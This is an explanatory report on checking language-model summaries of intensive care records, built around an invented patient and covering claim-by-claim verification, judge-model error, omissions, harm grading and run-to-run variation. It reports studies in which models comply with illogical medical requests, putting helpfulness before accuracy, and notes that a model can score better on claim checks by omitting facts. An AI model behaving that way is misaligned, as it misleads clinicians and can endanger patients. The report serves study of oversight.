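# Safety oversight of large language models that read patient records in intensive care

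## How language models came to read intensive care records

A large language model is a computer system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to instructions. Hospitals now connect these models to the electronic health record, the digital file that holds a patient's notes, measurements, test results, orders and medications. A doctor can ask the model to summarize a stay, answer a question about an old test result, or draft a note. Researchers have studied this mostly on general wards and in clinics. In intensive care, the record grows by the hour, and sedated patients cannot correct mistakes about them.

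### The intensive care unit and its record

An intensive care unit is a hospital department for patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. *The Role of Palliative Care in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* reproduces the definition from the World Federation of Societies of Intensive and Critical Care Medicine, which mentions specialised nursing, closer monitoring and "multiple modalities of physiologic organ support to sustain life". Organ support can be a ventilator that breathes for the patient or a drug infusion that maintains blood pressure. Intensive care also has more nurses per patient. In Japan, it has one nurse for every two patients, while a general ward has one for every seven or ten, according to *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission*.

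*Data Representation Structure to Support Clinical Decision-Making* describes a children's intensive care unit whose record system stores data from bedside monitors, ventilators, infusion pumps, the pharmacy and the laboratory alongside clinicians' typed notes. Clinicians there still have to search several sections of the record to work out how a child is doing. *Standardized Comparison of Voice-Based Information and Documentation Systems* reports that an intensive care patient produces more than 1,000 data points an hour. That comes to more than 200,000 in nine days.

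The record contains only a sample of what the bedside devices measure. Hospital systems usually store one value per measurement every 15, 30 or 60 minutes, and *Exploring the clinical relevance of vital signs statistical calculations* reports that more than 99% of the data the devices generate is lost. If a patient's blood pressure collapses for four minutes between two stored values, the episode may be missing from the record unless a nurse wrote it down, and a language model cannot recover missing data.

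Much of the important information about a patient is in the notes. Livieratos, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for Clinical Narrative Processing* that clinicians rely on free text for histories, symptoms and plans that standard codes cannot convey. In intensive care, doctors and nurses on successive shifts write these notes, as do pharmacists, physiotherapists and visiting specialists.

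### Doreen Pike, an invented patient

Doreen Pike, a fictional patient, is 68 and has chronic lung disease. Her problems are common in intensive care. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, cites a prevalence of around 30% for sepsis during intensive care stays and an incidence of acute kidney injury that can exceed 50%.

Pike arrives with pneumonia and septic shock, in which the body's reaction to an infection lowers blood pressure so much that the organs don't get enough blood. She is too breathless to talk, and a nurse enters "no known allergies". Doctors sedate her, put her on a ventilator and start norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. By day nine she needs much less norepinephrine, but her kidneys are getting worse. Her creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, has risen from 1.1 to 2.6 mg/dL. She also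 has a new fever, and the team is considering switching her to piperacillin–tazobactam, a penicillin.

In 2013, an anaesthetist at another hospital wrote that amoxicillin, also a penicillin, had made Pike's throat swell and her blood pressure collapse. Nobody copied this into the allergy field. The note is deep in the file from that hospital, and such files can run to hundreds of pages (Stanford, 2025). Another old entry, from 2025, records that Pike told her lung doctor she would accept a ventilator for a while if recovery was likely, but did not want to live on one. This matters now because two attempts to let her breathe unaided have failed, and the team has begun to discuss a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe that makes longer ventilation easier.

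### How the models reached the record

Software could process codes and medication lists long before it could interpret free-text notes well. Earlier language software could extract facts from the notes, but a program trained on one hospital's notes typically did badly on another's, as Livieratos and colleagues recount. General-purpose language models offered a way around this problem, and ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought them to doctors' attention.

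The models lacked access to the chart. When Stanford gave its staff a secure web application for language models in January 2024, they had to copy and paste from the record, which limited its use for long histories. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe how the hospital then built ChatEHR, an assistant inside the record system. A hospital of the University of Louvain in Belgium piloted a similar assistant with 28 physicians. Duke University's health system opened its own tool, Scout, to 8,306 staff accounts in July 2026. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, counted 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks between September 2025 and early August 2026. About 40% of the tasks were summaries.

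The best national estimates for the United States come from the American Hospital Association's technology survey. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analysed the 2024 answers of 2,174 hospitals. They estimated that 31.5% had a language model integrated with the record system and that another 24.7% planned to have one within a year. Among major teaching hospitals, 53.9% had one, compared with 25.9% of non-teaching hospitals. Adoption also differed by record vendor, at 48.8% of hospitals with Epic, the market leader, and 15.6% of those with Oracle.

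A year later, the same three researchers found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, which produces new text or other content. That figure includes tools outside the record system, and the figure comparable to the earlier 31.5% is 61%. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that turns a recorded consultation into a note, which need not involve the patient's older chart. Fewer hospitals had a model summarise charts, with 33% doing so for nursing handoff and 26% for a patient's move to another place of care. Generative AI wrote discharge summaries for patients at 34% of hospitals. AI for clinical decision support, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient, was reported by 54%, but that count also includes older predictive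 tools.

Neither survey reports intensive care separately. At Duke, 219 of the 2,534 users with a recorded specialty worked in anaesthesiology and critical care, so the tools do reach these units. Research on language models in critical care is sparse. Shi and colleagues found 41 papers up to August 2025, covering decision support, documentation, and education or communication with patients, and concluded that the models were "not yet ICU experts". Many of those papers tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the conclusion about ability is dated, but the shortage of studies is still a concern.

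Until recently, a hospital that wanted a general assistant for its charts often had to build one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced a link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic (*Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, 2026). Clinicians can use it in ChatGPT or, in some deployments, inside the chart, to ask, for instance, what has changed since a patient's last visit. OpenAI reports that physicians gave 4,363 ratings to responses across 27 clinical uses, including handoff summaries, and rated 99.1% of responses safe. Each rating covered a whole response, so the figure does not show how many individual statements were wrong or what the responses left out.

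### From the record to the screen

Between Pike's chart and a paragraph on her doctor's screen there are several steps, and a fact can drop out at any of them.

Before a model reads a record, someone with permission to open it must decide how much of it to send. Privacy law limits who may open a record, and the Epic link works through each clinician's own sign-in, as OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* explains. The link is read-only, so it cannot place an order or change the chart. In ChatEHR, the user picks data sources and a time range from a menu. A wider range costs more. At Duke, the median model fee was $1.51 for a task over the whole record and $0.13 for one over a 30-day window. Duke phased out the all-time option between May and July 2026 in favor of a two-year window. For Pike, two years would include her wish from 2025 but exclude the allergy note from 2013,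 so the model could not report that note.

Software next fetches the selected data and converts them into a form that the model can process. Stanford's engineers first used a reporting database that updated every night, according to *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), published by the university's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Clinicians needed fresher data, so the engineers moved to Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard format in which hospital systems exchange records. In intensive care, a norepinephrine rate recorded the day before may be useless by morning. OpenAI's list of what clinicians can review through the Epic link includes notes, medications, conditions, encounters and laboratory results, but not ventilator settings or infusion rates, so an intensive care unit would have to test whether its own configuration delivers them.

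A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Engineers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Stanford's method loads the entire selection into the window. Some of its records run to 20 million tokens, and when a record is too long, the software splits it, sends the parts to the model in parallel and combines the replies. Stanford HAI describes separate calls for medications, laboratory results and procedures. This is quick, but it can separate related information. Since day six, Pike has been on vancomycin, an antibiotic that the kidneys clear and that can also injure them. If one call covers her creatinine and another covers her drugs, neither includes both, and the connection can only appear when the software combines the replies.

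Duke's Scout instead uses retrieval, searching the record in several rounds for passages relevant to the question and giving the model only those. At Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *EHR-MCP*, had the model do the searching itself. They gave GPT-4.1 tools for querying the hospital's database and tested it on six infection-control tasks, using the records of eight patients. Retrieval copes well with very long records, but if the search misses the 2013 note, the finished text won't show that anything is missing. In May 2026, Duke's developers also found during testing that a search component could fail midway and leave Scout without supporting evidence just as it generated its answer. They moved the evidence check to immediately before the answer and added two tests that run before every deployment.

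The model receives an instruction along with the data. The clinician types part of it, such as "summarize this admission", and the developers add a fixed text, the system prompt, to every request. Stanford's developers use theirs to restrict the model to facts in the supplied notes, and to have it explain when information is missing or may lie outside the chosen time range. They picked that prompt from three candidates after a physician had scored 150 answers drawn from ten patients' records. Such a prompt makes good behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it.

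The model then produces its answer one token at a time, each a likely continuation of the record and any other text before it. The answer is fluent whether or not the record supports it. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary task at Duke noticed that the model sometimes misread doses that doctors had described in words, and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and Yeh and colleagues write that only reviewers familiar with the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the mistake. None of the faulty output reached a patient's chart. Duke now forbids the model to calculate doses and has it copy medication details word for word.

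The last step is to display the answer. At Duke the median wait is about 40 seconds, and every claim in Scout's answer has a citation that opens the source note or value. This makes checking much quicker, though a citation can only attach to something that is in the text. Citations also help only if the doctor clicks on them, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its mistakes, makes that less likely.

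### What a good summary would contain

On the morning of day nine, a good summary for the doctor taking over Pike's care might run like this:

> The patient is a 68-year-old woman with chronic lung disease, on day 9 of her admission with septic shock from pneumonia. Her norepinephrine has been reduced from 0.40 to 0.08 micrograms/kg/min since day 2. She is still ventilated on 45% oxygen and failed breathing trials on days 7 and 8. She developed a new fever overnight, and cultures are pending. Her creatinine was 1.1 on admission, 1.9 on day 7 and 2.6 today, and her urine output is 20 ml/hour. She has been on vancomycin since day 6. Her allergy field lists no known allergies, but a 2013 anaesthetic note records throat swelling and collapse after amoxicillin, which needs clarifying before she is given any penicillin. A 2025 clinic note records that she accepts ventilation for a time if recovery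 is likely but does not want it long term.

The summary gives the kidney values as a trend, because 2.6 alone would not show whether her kidney function is improving or worsening. It leaves the conflict over the allergy for a human to settle, and it keeps the condition that Pike attached to her wish.

A worse summary might contain unsupported claims, which are statements that the patient's record does not back. If it said that Pike started dialysis on day eight, when her chart never mentions dialysis, that would be a hallucination, an unsupported claim about something that appears nowhere in the record. If it gave today's creatinine as 1.6, or said without qualification that she "refuses ventilation", that would be an inaccuracy, an unsupported claim that contradicts the record. Many writers use "hallucination" for both. Livieratos and colleagues, for example, apply it to any plausible-sounding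 but incorrect statement.

An omission is a clinically important fact in the record that the output leaves out. If the output leaves out the 2013 note, every sentence in it about Pike could be true and she could still get the penicillin. "No known allergies" is harder to classify, because the allergy field supports it but the 2013 note contradicts it.

Whoever oversees such a system needs to know whether an output is right, whether the system would give the same answer again, and whether it will still be right next month. The direct way to test whether an output is right is a claim check, which splits it into single factual claims and compares each with the record. Clinicians rarely have time for that, so developers often use a judge model, a language model that grades the output of another and can itself be mistaken. Answers can also vary when the chart has not changed. A doctor who asks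 twice about Pike's allergies might get the 2013 note in only one of the answers. Drift is a change over time in how a system behaves or performs, whether the model, the records or the way people use it has changed. To catch it, a hospital can retest the system on a reference set, a fixed collection of records, instructions and clinician-approved answers that could usefully include Pike's chart.

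## Checking a summary against the record, claim by claim

One sentence in the good summary of Doreen Pike's stay makes four claims: she is still on a ventilator, her oxygen is at 45%, she failed a breathing trial on day 7, and she failed another on day 8. A doctor reading the whole sentence might accept it because they can see the ventilator. A claim check would require separate evidence for each claim, which makes a wrong day harder to miss.

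To check a summary, software splits it into single claims and searches the record for passages relevant to each one. It gives each claim and its passages to a judge model, which labels the claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the record. The software then counts the labels.

### From FActScore to VeriFact

This way of counting claims comes from FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023 and tested on biographies, using Wikipedia as the reference. As Shah and colleagues explain, FActScore breaks a text into atomic facts and computes the percentage that a reliable source supports. A summary with 30 facts, 27 of them supported, scores 90%. The score measures the precision of what the text states and doesn't account for what it leaves out.

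It is harder to check claims against a patient's chart than against an encyclopedia. The chart repeats the same fact many times, sometimes in conflicting versions, and much of what it says is true only for a while. For example, "She is on norepinephrine" may be true on Tuesday but no longer true by Friday.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to patient charts. The software breaks up the record as well as the summary, turning each note into a list of short facts stored with the note's type, its time and its author's role. For each claim, the software searches these facts by meaning and by matching words, ranks the results again with a second model, and passes the best ones to the judge in chronological order. The judge returns a short explanation and one of three verdicts, which are "Supported", "Not Supported" if the record contradicts the claim or supports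 it only in part, and "Not Addressed" if the record never mentions it.

VeriFact's worked example is an intensive care case. A model had summarized the stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct and septic shock, and VeriFact split the summary into 30 claims and marked 27 as supported. One of the claims it did not mark as supported was that doctors had intubated the man because his shock was getting worse. According to the nursing notes, they had put in the tube for a procedure and taken it out soon after he returned to the unit. A doctor who knew only that the man had been in shock would probably believe the summary's version.

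The example also shows that the verdicts can be inconsistent. VeriFact marked the man's history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, as Not Supported because the retrieved facts did not mention it. By the definitions, that should be Not Addressed, which is how the software classed his vomiting for the same reason. A study's total of unsupported claims is therefore probably more reliable than its split between hallucinations and inaccuracies.

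To measure how often the judge was right, Chung and colleagues had 25 clinicians label 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' stays. The patients came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the work took 1,618 hours in total, or nearly two and a half minutes per verdict. At that pace, one clinician would need more than an hour to check a summary of 30 claims.

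The main argument for using a judge model is that checking every claim by hand takes too long at scale. DIHI (2026), from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, describes a tool that writes shift-change handovers for a cardiothoracic intensive care unit. Its validation covered 8,924 outputs and involved two critical care reviewers. If each output contained 30 claims, checking them all by hand at the VeriFact pace would take nearly 11,000 hours. A validation of that size needs either coarser review or some automation.

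How the software splits the text also affects the result. Chung and colleagues tried both whole sentences and single claims. Of the sentences from summaries that doctors had written, 19.8% could not be true or false because they were fragments, instructions or questions. When a language model rewrote the same text as single claims, the share fell to 0.4%. Single claims also gave about 2.2 times as many units as sentences. If a sentence contains four facts and one of them is a wrong dose, the whole sentence counts as wrong when the unit is a sentence, but only a quarter of its claims do when the unit is a claim. Readers therefore need to know which unit the researchers counted to interpret an error rate.

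VeriFact's verdicts matched the clinicians' settled view on up to 92.7% of statements, while the best agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues suggest that the software therefore does this job better than the average clinician. But the comparison favors the software, because its verdicts were compared with a majority vote that other clinicians had helped to correct. The 88.5% comes from comparing individual clinicians with each other, so mistakes by either one could lower the agreement.

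Overall agreement can also be high when a judge misses every error, if most claims are correct. In the bile duct case, a judge that always answered "Supported" would have matched VeriFact's verdicts on 90% of claims and caught no errors. The clinicians' labels serve as the answer key, but they are least reliable on the claims that might be wrong, which matter most for a safety check. Where at least one clinician had marked a model-written claim as Not Supported, agreement was 34%. Some of that drop is expected, because selecting claims this way excludes those that every clinician marked Supported. But a statistic that corrects for chance agreement was also close to zero, at 0.09.

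A claim marked Not Addressed may still be true. The doctors who wrote the original summaries had talked to the patients and read notes from other wards that MIMIC-III does not contain. If a patient's sister tells a nurse something important and a doctor puts it in the summary before anyone enters it in the chart, a claim check will flag it.

### Two or three errors per summary at Stanford

Shah and colleagues used a simplified version of VeriFact on ChatEHR. Their 10% sample of conversations between 9 September and 1 December 2025 contained 719 summaries, which averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each (0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies). About half of the summaries had one or none, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.7. A pilot in July 2025 had given a similar average of 2.49 across 447 summaries.

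The researchers also manually reviewed errors from the pilot. Most involved putting events in the wrong order, mixing up numbers such as laboratory values or vital signs, crediting an action to the wrong person, or misreading the overall care plan, such as mistaking a lung workup for a heart workup.

Any of these errors could affect Pike's care. If a summary put the rise in her creatinine before the start of vancomycin, the drug would appear not to have caused it. If it attributed her wishes about ventilation to her sister, the team might give them less weight.

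Dates also caused trouble in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, which used records from MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III. Fifteen surgeons compared 150 pairs of summaries and gave 35 ratings of 1 or 2 for correctness. Of these ratings, 26 concerned cases that at first appeared to be mistakes about the number of days since the operation.

Stanford's pipeline is coarser than VeriFact. It cuts both the summary and the record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters, roughly 80 words, and retrieves up to 200 pieces of the record for each piece of the summary. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then answers yes or no to whether the record supports every relevant fact in the summary piece, and explains why in one or two sentences. A second prompt counts and sorts the errors mentioned in the explanation. If a piece has four mistakes and the explanation covers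 only two, the count will be too low. An error in the 50 characters that neighboring pieces share could be counted twice.

Retrieval can also make a true statement look like a hallucination if the search misses the one note that supports it, because the judge never receives that note. Two hundred pieces come to at most 100,000 characters, or perhaps 25,000 tokens, which is a small fraction of Stanford's longest records. Shah and colleagues give no figures for how often their judge flags a correct claim or misses a wrong one, so 2.33 is best read as the number of problems the pipeline reported, which may be higher or lower than the real number.

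### Epic's summaries

In August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues posted a preprint evaluating Epic IP Insights, a summary tool built into Epic's record system, at seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an online digest of the preprint, reports that the tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. The researchers built an AI detector that split each summary into "atomic content units", or roughly single claims. They developed the detector on 30 summaries, validated it on five and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinations. These figures deserve more caution than Stanford's because they are second-hand, and a digest can misstate a number or omit a qualification.

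Yesil Science goes too far in concluding that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts. A flag is the detector's output, which can be wrong, and the digest does not separate claims that appear nowhere in the chart from claims that contradict it.

The digest reports that the tool used on average only 5.8% of the available notes, and calls this cherry-picking. But according to Epic's *AI for Clinicians*, a product named Inpatient Insights, apparently the same tool, analyses recent patient data and highlights important updates. A tool meant to tell a doctor what has changed since yesterday doesn't need to use every note in the file. The low figure is a problem if clinicians mistake the output for a summary of the whole history. In Pike's case, such a tool would probably pick up the new fever and miss the 2013 note.

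When the tool produced a second summary, the two texts were identical in 32.7% of 385 pairs and had the same meaning in 37.9%. A claim check covers only the text it is run on, so a clean result for one summary is little evidence that the next one a doctor generates will be accurate. The clinicians who used the tool seem to have been wary. In a survey, 97.8% found it easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification.

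The Epic and Stanford results are not directly comparable. Stanford counts errors per summary, while the Epic figure is a share of claims. Epic's 11.79% of 40,452 claims is about 4,770, or seven flagged claims per summary, which is three times Stanford's 2.33. This doesn't show that Epic's tool is three times worse, because its summaries had about 60 claims each, and a longer summary has more chances to be wrong. The judges, patients and tasks also differed, and Stanford's method can count several errors in one piece of text as one. A fair comparison would require running both tools on the same charts, with the same judge and definitions.

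Published hallucination rates vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies. Half of them used intensive care data, but only one analysed the risk to patients.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge model can miss wrong claims or flag correct ones. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong claims it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct claims it lets through. Because most claims in a summary are correct, even a small loss of specificity produces many false alarms.

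Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 claims are wrong. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 flags 90 of them. If its specificity is 0.97, it also flags 3% of the 900 correct claims, which is 27. That makes 117 flags, so the hospital sees an error rate of 11.7% when the real one is 10%. In general:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect screening tests:

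true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies it to the 11.79% from the Epic evaluation. The sensitivities and specificities are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated true rate | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 12.1% | 7% |
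| 0.90 | 0.97 | 10.1% | 23% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 8.0% | 39% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.2% | 83% |
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 13.1% | 22% |

A judge with a specificity of about 0.88 wrongly flags about one correct claim in eight. False alarms alone could therefore account for an error rate of 11.79%, even if the summaries were perfect.

The same arithmetic applies roughly to Stanford's count. If its summaries had 30 claims each, and its judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, more than a third of the 2.33 errors counted per summary would be false alarms.

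On the five validation summaries in the Epic study, the detector agreed with physicians on 286 of 295 claims (96.95%). If the claims were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 94% to 98%. The real uncertainty is larger because the claims come from five summaries, and a detector that misreads one patient's chart may misjudge several claims from it.

A bigger difficulty is that agreement counts missed errors and false alarms together. Suppose 35 of the 295 claims were actually wrong, which is about 12%. If all nine disagreements were errors that the detector missed, it caught 26 of 35, a sensitivity of 74%, and the corrected rate for the whole study would be about 16%. If all nine were false alarms, the specificity was 96.5% and the corrected rate would be just under 9%. Both cases fit the reported agreement of 96.95%. Also, 35 wrong claims are too few to measure sensitivity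 precisely. If a detector caught 32 of them, the confidence interval would still run from about 78% to 97%.

The validation rules out a useless detector and makes it likely that Epic's tool had a real problem with unsupported claims. It can't establish whether the rate was 9% or 16%, and it provides little evidence about rare but important claims, such as allergies, because five summaries might contain only five of them. A better validation would cover many patients, include extra claims from the categories where errors are most dangerous, and report sensitivity and specificity separately. Physicians should label the claims before they see the detector's verdicts, so the verdicts don't sway them.

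The correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in daily use as in the validation, but they may well differ between a three-day stay on a ward and five weeks in intensive care. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that, where researchers had compared judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. They list known biases, including a preference for longer answers and for outputs from related models. Judges can also miss the same things as the models they grade.

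That last problem is the most worrying for a claim check. If the summarizer and the judge both misread "vancomycin held" as "vancomycin continued", the judge will approve a wrong summary. VeriFact used the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write the summaries, split them into claims and judge them, though with different instructions. Using a judge from another developer or taking a vote among several judges should help somewhat, but not when all the models misread the same abbreviation.

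### Facts that the summary leaves out

A claim check tests whether the record supports each claim in the summary, so it doesn't detect facts that the summary omits. A summary that leaves out Pike's reaction to amoxicillin can still score 100%.

A model can improve this score by writing less. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, which used Irish intensive care records, found this pattern in some older models. GPT-4 produced four hallucinations, such as a plan to stop noradrenaline (norepinephrine) after the patient had left intensive care. ChatGPT and Llama 2 produced none, so a claim check alone would have ranked them above GPT-4, even though their summaries were less useful. They stated fewer facts, and reviewers complained that crucial events and treatments were missing.

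Omissions are common when someone looks for them. Kornblith and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarize 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Ten percent of the summaries had inaccuracies and 42% had hallucinations, but 47% left out something clinically relevant, most often from the physical examination or the patient's account of the problem. These figures, especially the one for hallucinations, may not apply to newer models.

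A more recent trial supports this. For ten weeks from August 2025, Stanford sent draft discharge summaries every morning to the 11 physicians of a 24-bed hospital unit. In feedback on 100 drafts, the physicians reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in only 2%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. These physicians knew the patients, so they could notice what was missing. An intensive care doctor starting a night shift with ten unfamiliar patients is much less able to notice omissions.

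The omissions have different causes and need different remedies. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) lists three causes: events that happened later, data outside the notes, and details the model did not treat as important. A new summary can capture later events. Data outside the notes, such as ventilator settings, require another connection to the record system. A better instruction might change only the model's choice of details. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected physicians' feedback on 208 summaries, and the complaints also included omissions that arose because the record was too long for the tool.

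Software could also run the claim check in reverse, splitting the record into facts and looking for each one in the summary. Someone would still have to decide which facts matter, because a summary is supposed to leave out nearly everything. Pike's chart contains thousands of facts, most of them normal readings, and a list of everything missing from her summary would be about as long as the chart.

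In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians write down the key facts that a summary of a particular case must contain, and several language models then vote on whether each fact is there. The models' majority vote agreed closely with that of seven physicians, with a Cohen's kappa of 81%. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 100% would be perfect. This is good evidence that models can tell whether a listed fact is missing, but it doesn't show that they can choose the facts themselves.

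The method therefore suits a reference set, where clinicians can spend an afternoon listing the key facts for each case. It can't be applied directly to a live chart, because nobody has written such a list. An intensive care unit could partly make up for this by using a standing list for every patient: drug reactions anywhere in the file, limits on treatment, current organ support, antibiotics with their start dates, and results still pending. Software could then search the whole record for each item and warn the doctor if the summary omits something it finds. It would have to search further back than the summary tool does, because if both used a two-year window, both would miss an entry from 2013.

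### How much harm an error could do

Counting errors gives each one the same weight. A summary that credits the wrong doctor with a chest X-ray and one that gives Pike's creatinine as 1.6 instead of 2.6 each contain one error, but only the wrong creatinine could lead a pharmacist to keep giving her too much vancomycin.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues, 2025) proposes classifying errors by type and then separately evaluating the harm they could cause. The framework is for developers who compare successive versions of a system that writes medical documents, for example from consultations. Separating the two steps is sensible because a new prompt could halve the number of errors and still make the system more dangerous, if it removed trivial mistakes about dates and introduced a few about doses.

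In Stanford's pipeline, the judge grades each summary from 1 to 5 by the worst harm that could follow if clinicians used the text unedited. Level 1 is no harm; level 2 is mild harm, including extra monitoring or a longer stay; level 3 is harm that affects a patient's functioning or quality of life; level 4 is severe injury; and level 5 is death. Because the grade is based on the worst possible outcome rather than an average, a single dangerous error is enough to raise it.

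Averages hide such errors. Kornblith and colleagues graded harm from 0 to 7 and got a mean of 0.57, but three errors scored 4 or more, the range that starts with potential for permanent harm. Doctors' own summaries also contain potentially harmful errors. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. On the same 0-to-7 scale, the model's summaries averaged 0.84 and the doctors' 0.36. Those stays lasted three to six days on general medical wards, so the gap could be quite different for a patient like Pike.

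If the summary states that she has no known allergies and the search in Stanford's check returns the 2013 note, the judge should flag the claim as contradicted. But the search may well miss that note, which might describe a swollen throat without using the word "allergy". Nurses and doctors in intensive care also copy "no known allergies" from note to note. In VeriFact's example the judge received 25 facts for a single claim, and copies of that phrase could make up all 25. The judge would then mark the false statement as supported.

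The harm grade also fails when the summary leaves out allergies. Under Stanford's instructions, the judge grades only the unsupported facts found in the previous step and does not look for new problems. If that step found none, the judge must return level 1, no harm. An accurate summary of Pike's record that omitted her amoxicillin allergy would therefore get the best possible grade on the morning her team is considering a penicillin.

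A clinician grading the same omission would have to know about that decision. On day three, nobody was planning to change her antibiotics, so the missing note was unlikely to hurt her before someone found it. On day nine, the omission could kill her within minutes of the first dose. The summary and the 2013 note were the same on both days, so a harm grade for an intensive care summary needs to account for what the team is about to do as well as what the text gets wrong.

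## Why the same record can produce different answers

The 2013 allergy note can appear in one summary of Pike's chart and be missing from the next. One reason is that the model picks its words partly at random. Rewording the question or reordering the notes can also change the answer. If the chart contains a false statement, the model may question it in one context and repeat it as fact in another.

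### Random variation between runs

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors high scores:

probability of a token = exp(its score / temperature) / sum of exp(score / temperature) over all tokens

Suppose a summary of Pike's stay has reached the word "Allergies:" and only two continuations are possible, "none" with a score of 2 and "amoxicillin" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the software writes "none" 73% of the time and "amoxicillin" 27%. At 0.2, it writes "none" more than 99% of the time. At 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. Lowering the temperature makes this summary more predictable but also almost certain to leave out the reaction.

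In theory, a model run at a temperature of 0 should give the same text every time it receives the same prompt. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by asking an open model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

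The same record can produce different answers because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total rounds to 1,010. A shared server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server's chips add numbers. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text continues from a different word. Pike's summary could therefore depend on how busy the server is.

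Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of operations, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. A hospital that runs its own model could accept that delay, but one that buys access from a vendor has to rely on the vendor to offer the improved version.

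Repeated runs can also differ in how many mistakes they contain. *Prediction of outcomes after cardiac arrest by a generative artificial intelligence model* reports three runs in which ChatGPT-4 estimated outcomes for the same 713 patients. It gave irrational answers for 59 patients in the first run, 94 in the second and 100 in the third. Newer models have replaced ChatGPT-4, so these rates are dated, but a hospital that had tested it only once could have underestimated the number of irrational answers by about 40%.

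### Wording, order and length

A doctor might ask "Does she have any drug allergies?" or "Can we start piperacillin–tazobactam?" Both questions should lead to the 2013 note. But a system that uses retrieval searches the record based on the question, so the second might return her kidney results and cultures instead.

A question can also contain a mistake, such as "Since she has no allergies, which penicillin would you use?" Models tend to go along with such requests even when they have the knowledge to object. *When helpfulness backfires* first confirmed that five GPT and Llama models could match brand-name drugs with their generic names, then gave each model 50 illogical requests. One stated that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen, which is the same drug. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy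 in medical contexts* attributes the models' compliance to a tendency to put helpfulness before critical thinking.

Text that has no bearing on the patient can also shift an answer. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 physician-written cases. Adding a clearly labeled drug advert raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. Hospital charts don't normally contain adverts, but they do contain template text, old treatment plans and standard advice that no longer applies.

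The order of the notes can affect the answer because a model processes text as a sequence. Earlier language models tended to use facts at the beginning or end of a long input more reliably than facts in the middle, where an old anaesthetic note could easily end up. Length can also affect the answer. A few more nursing notes overnight could make the software split Pike's chart in a different place, separating her creatinine from her vancomycin.

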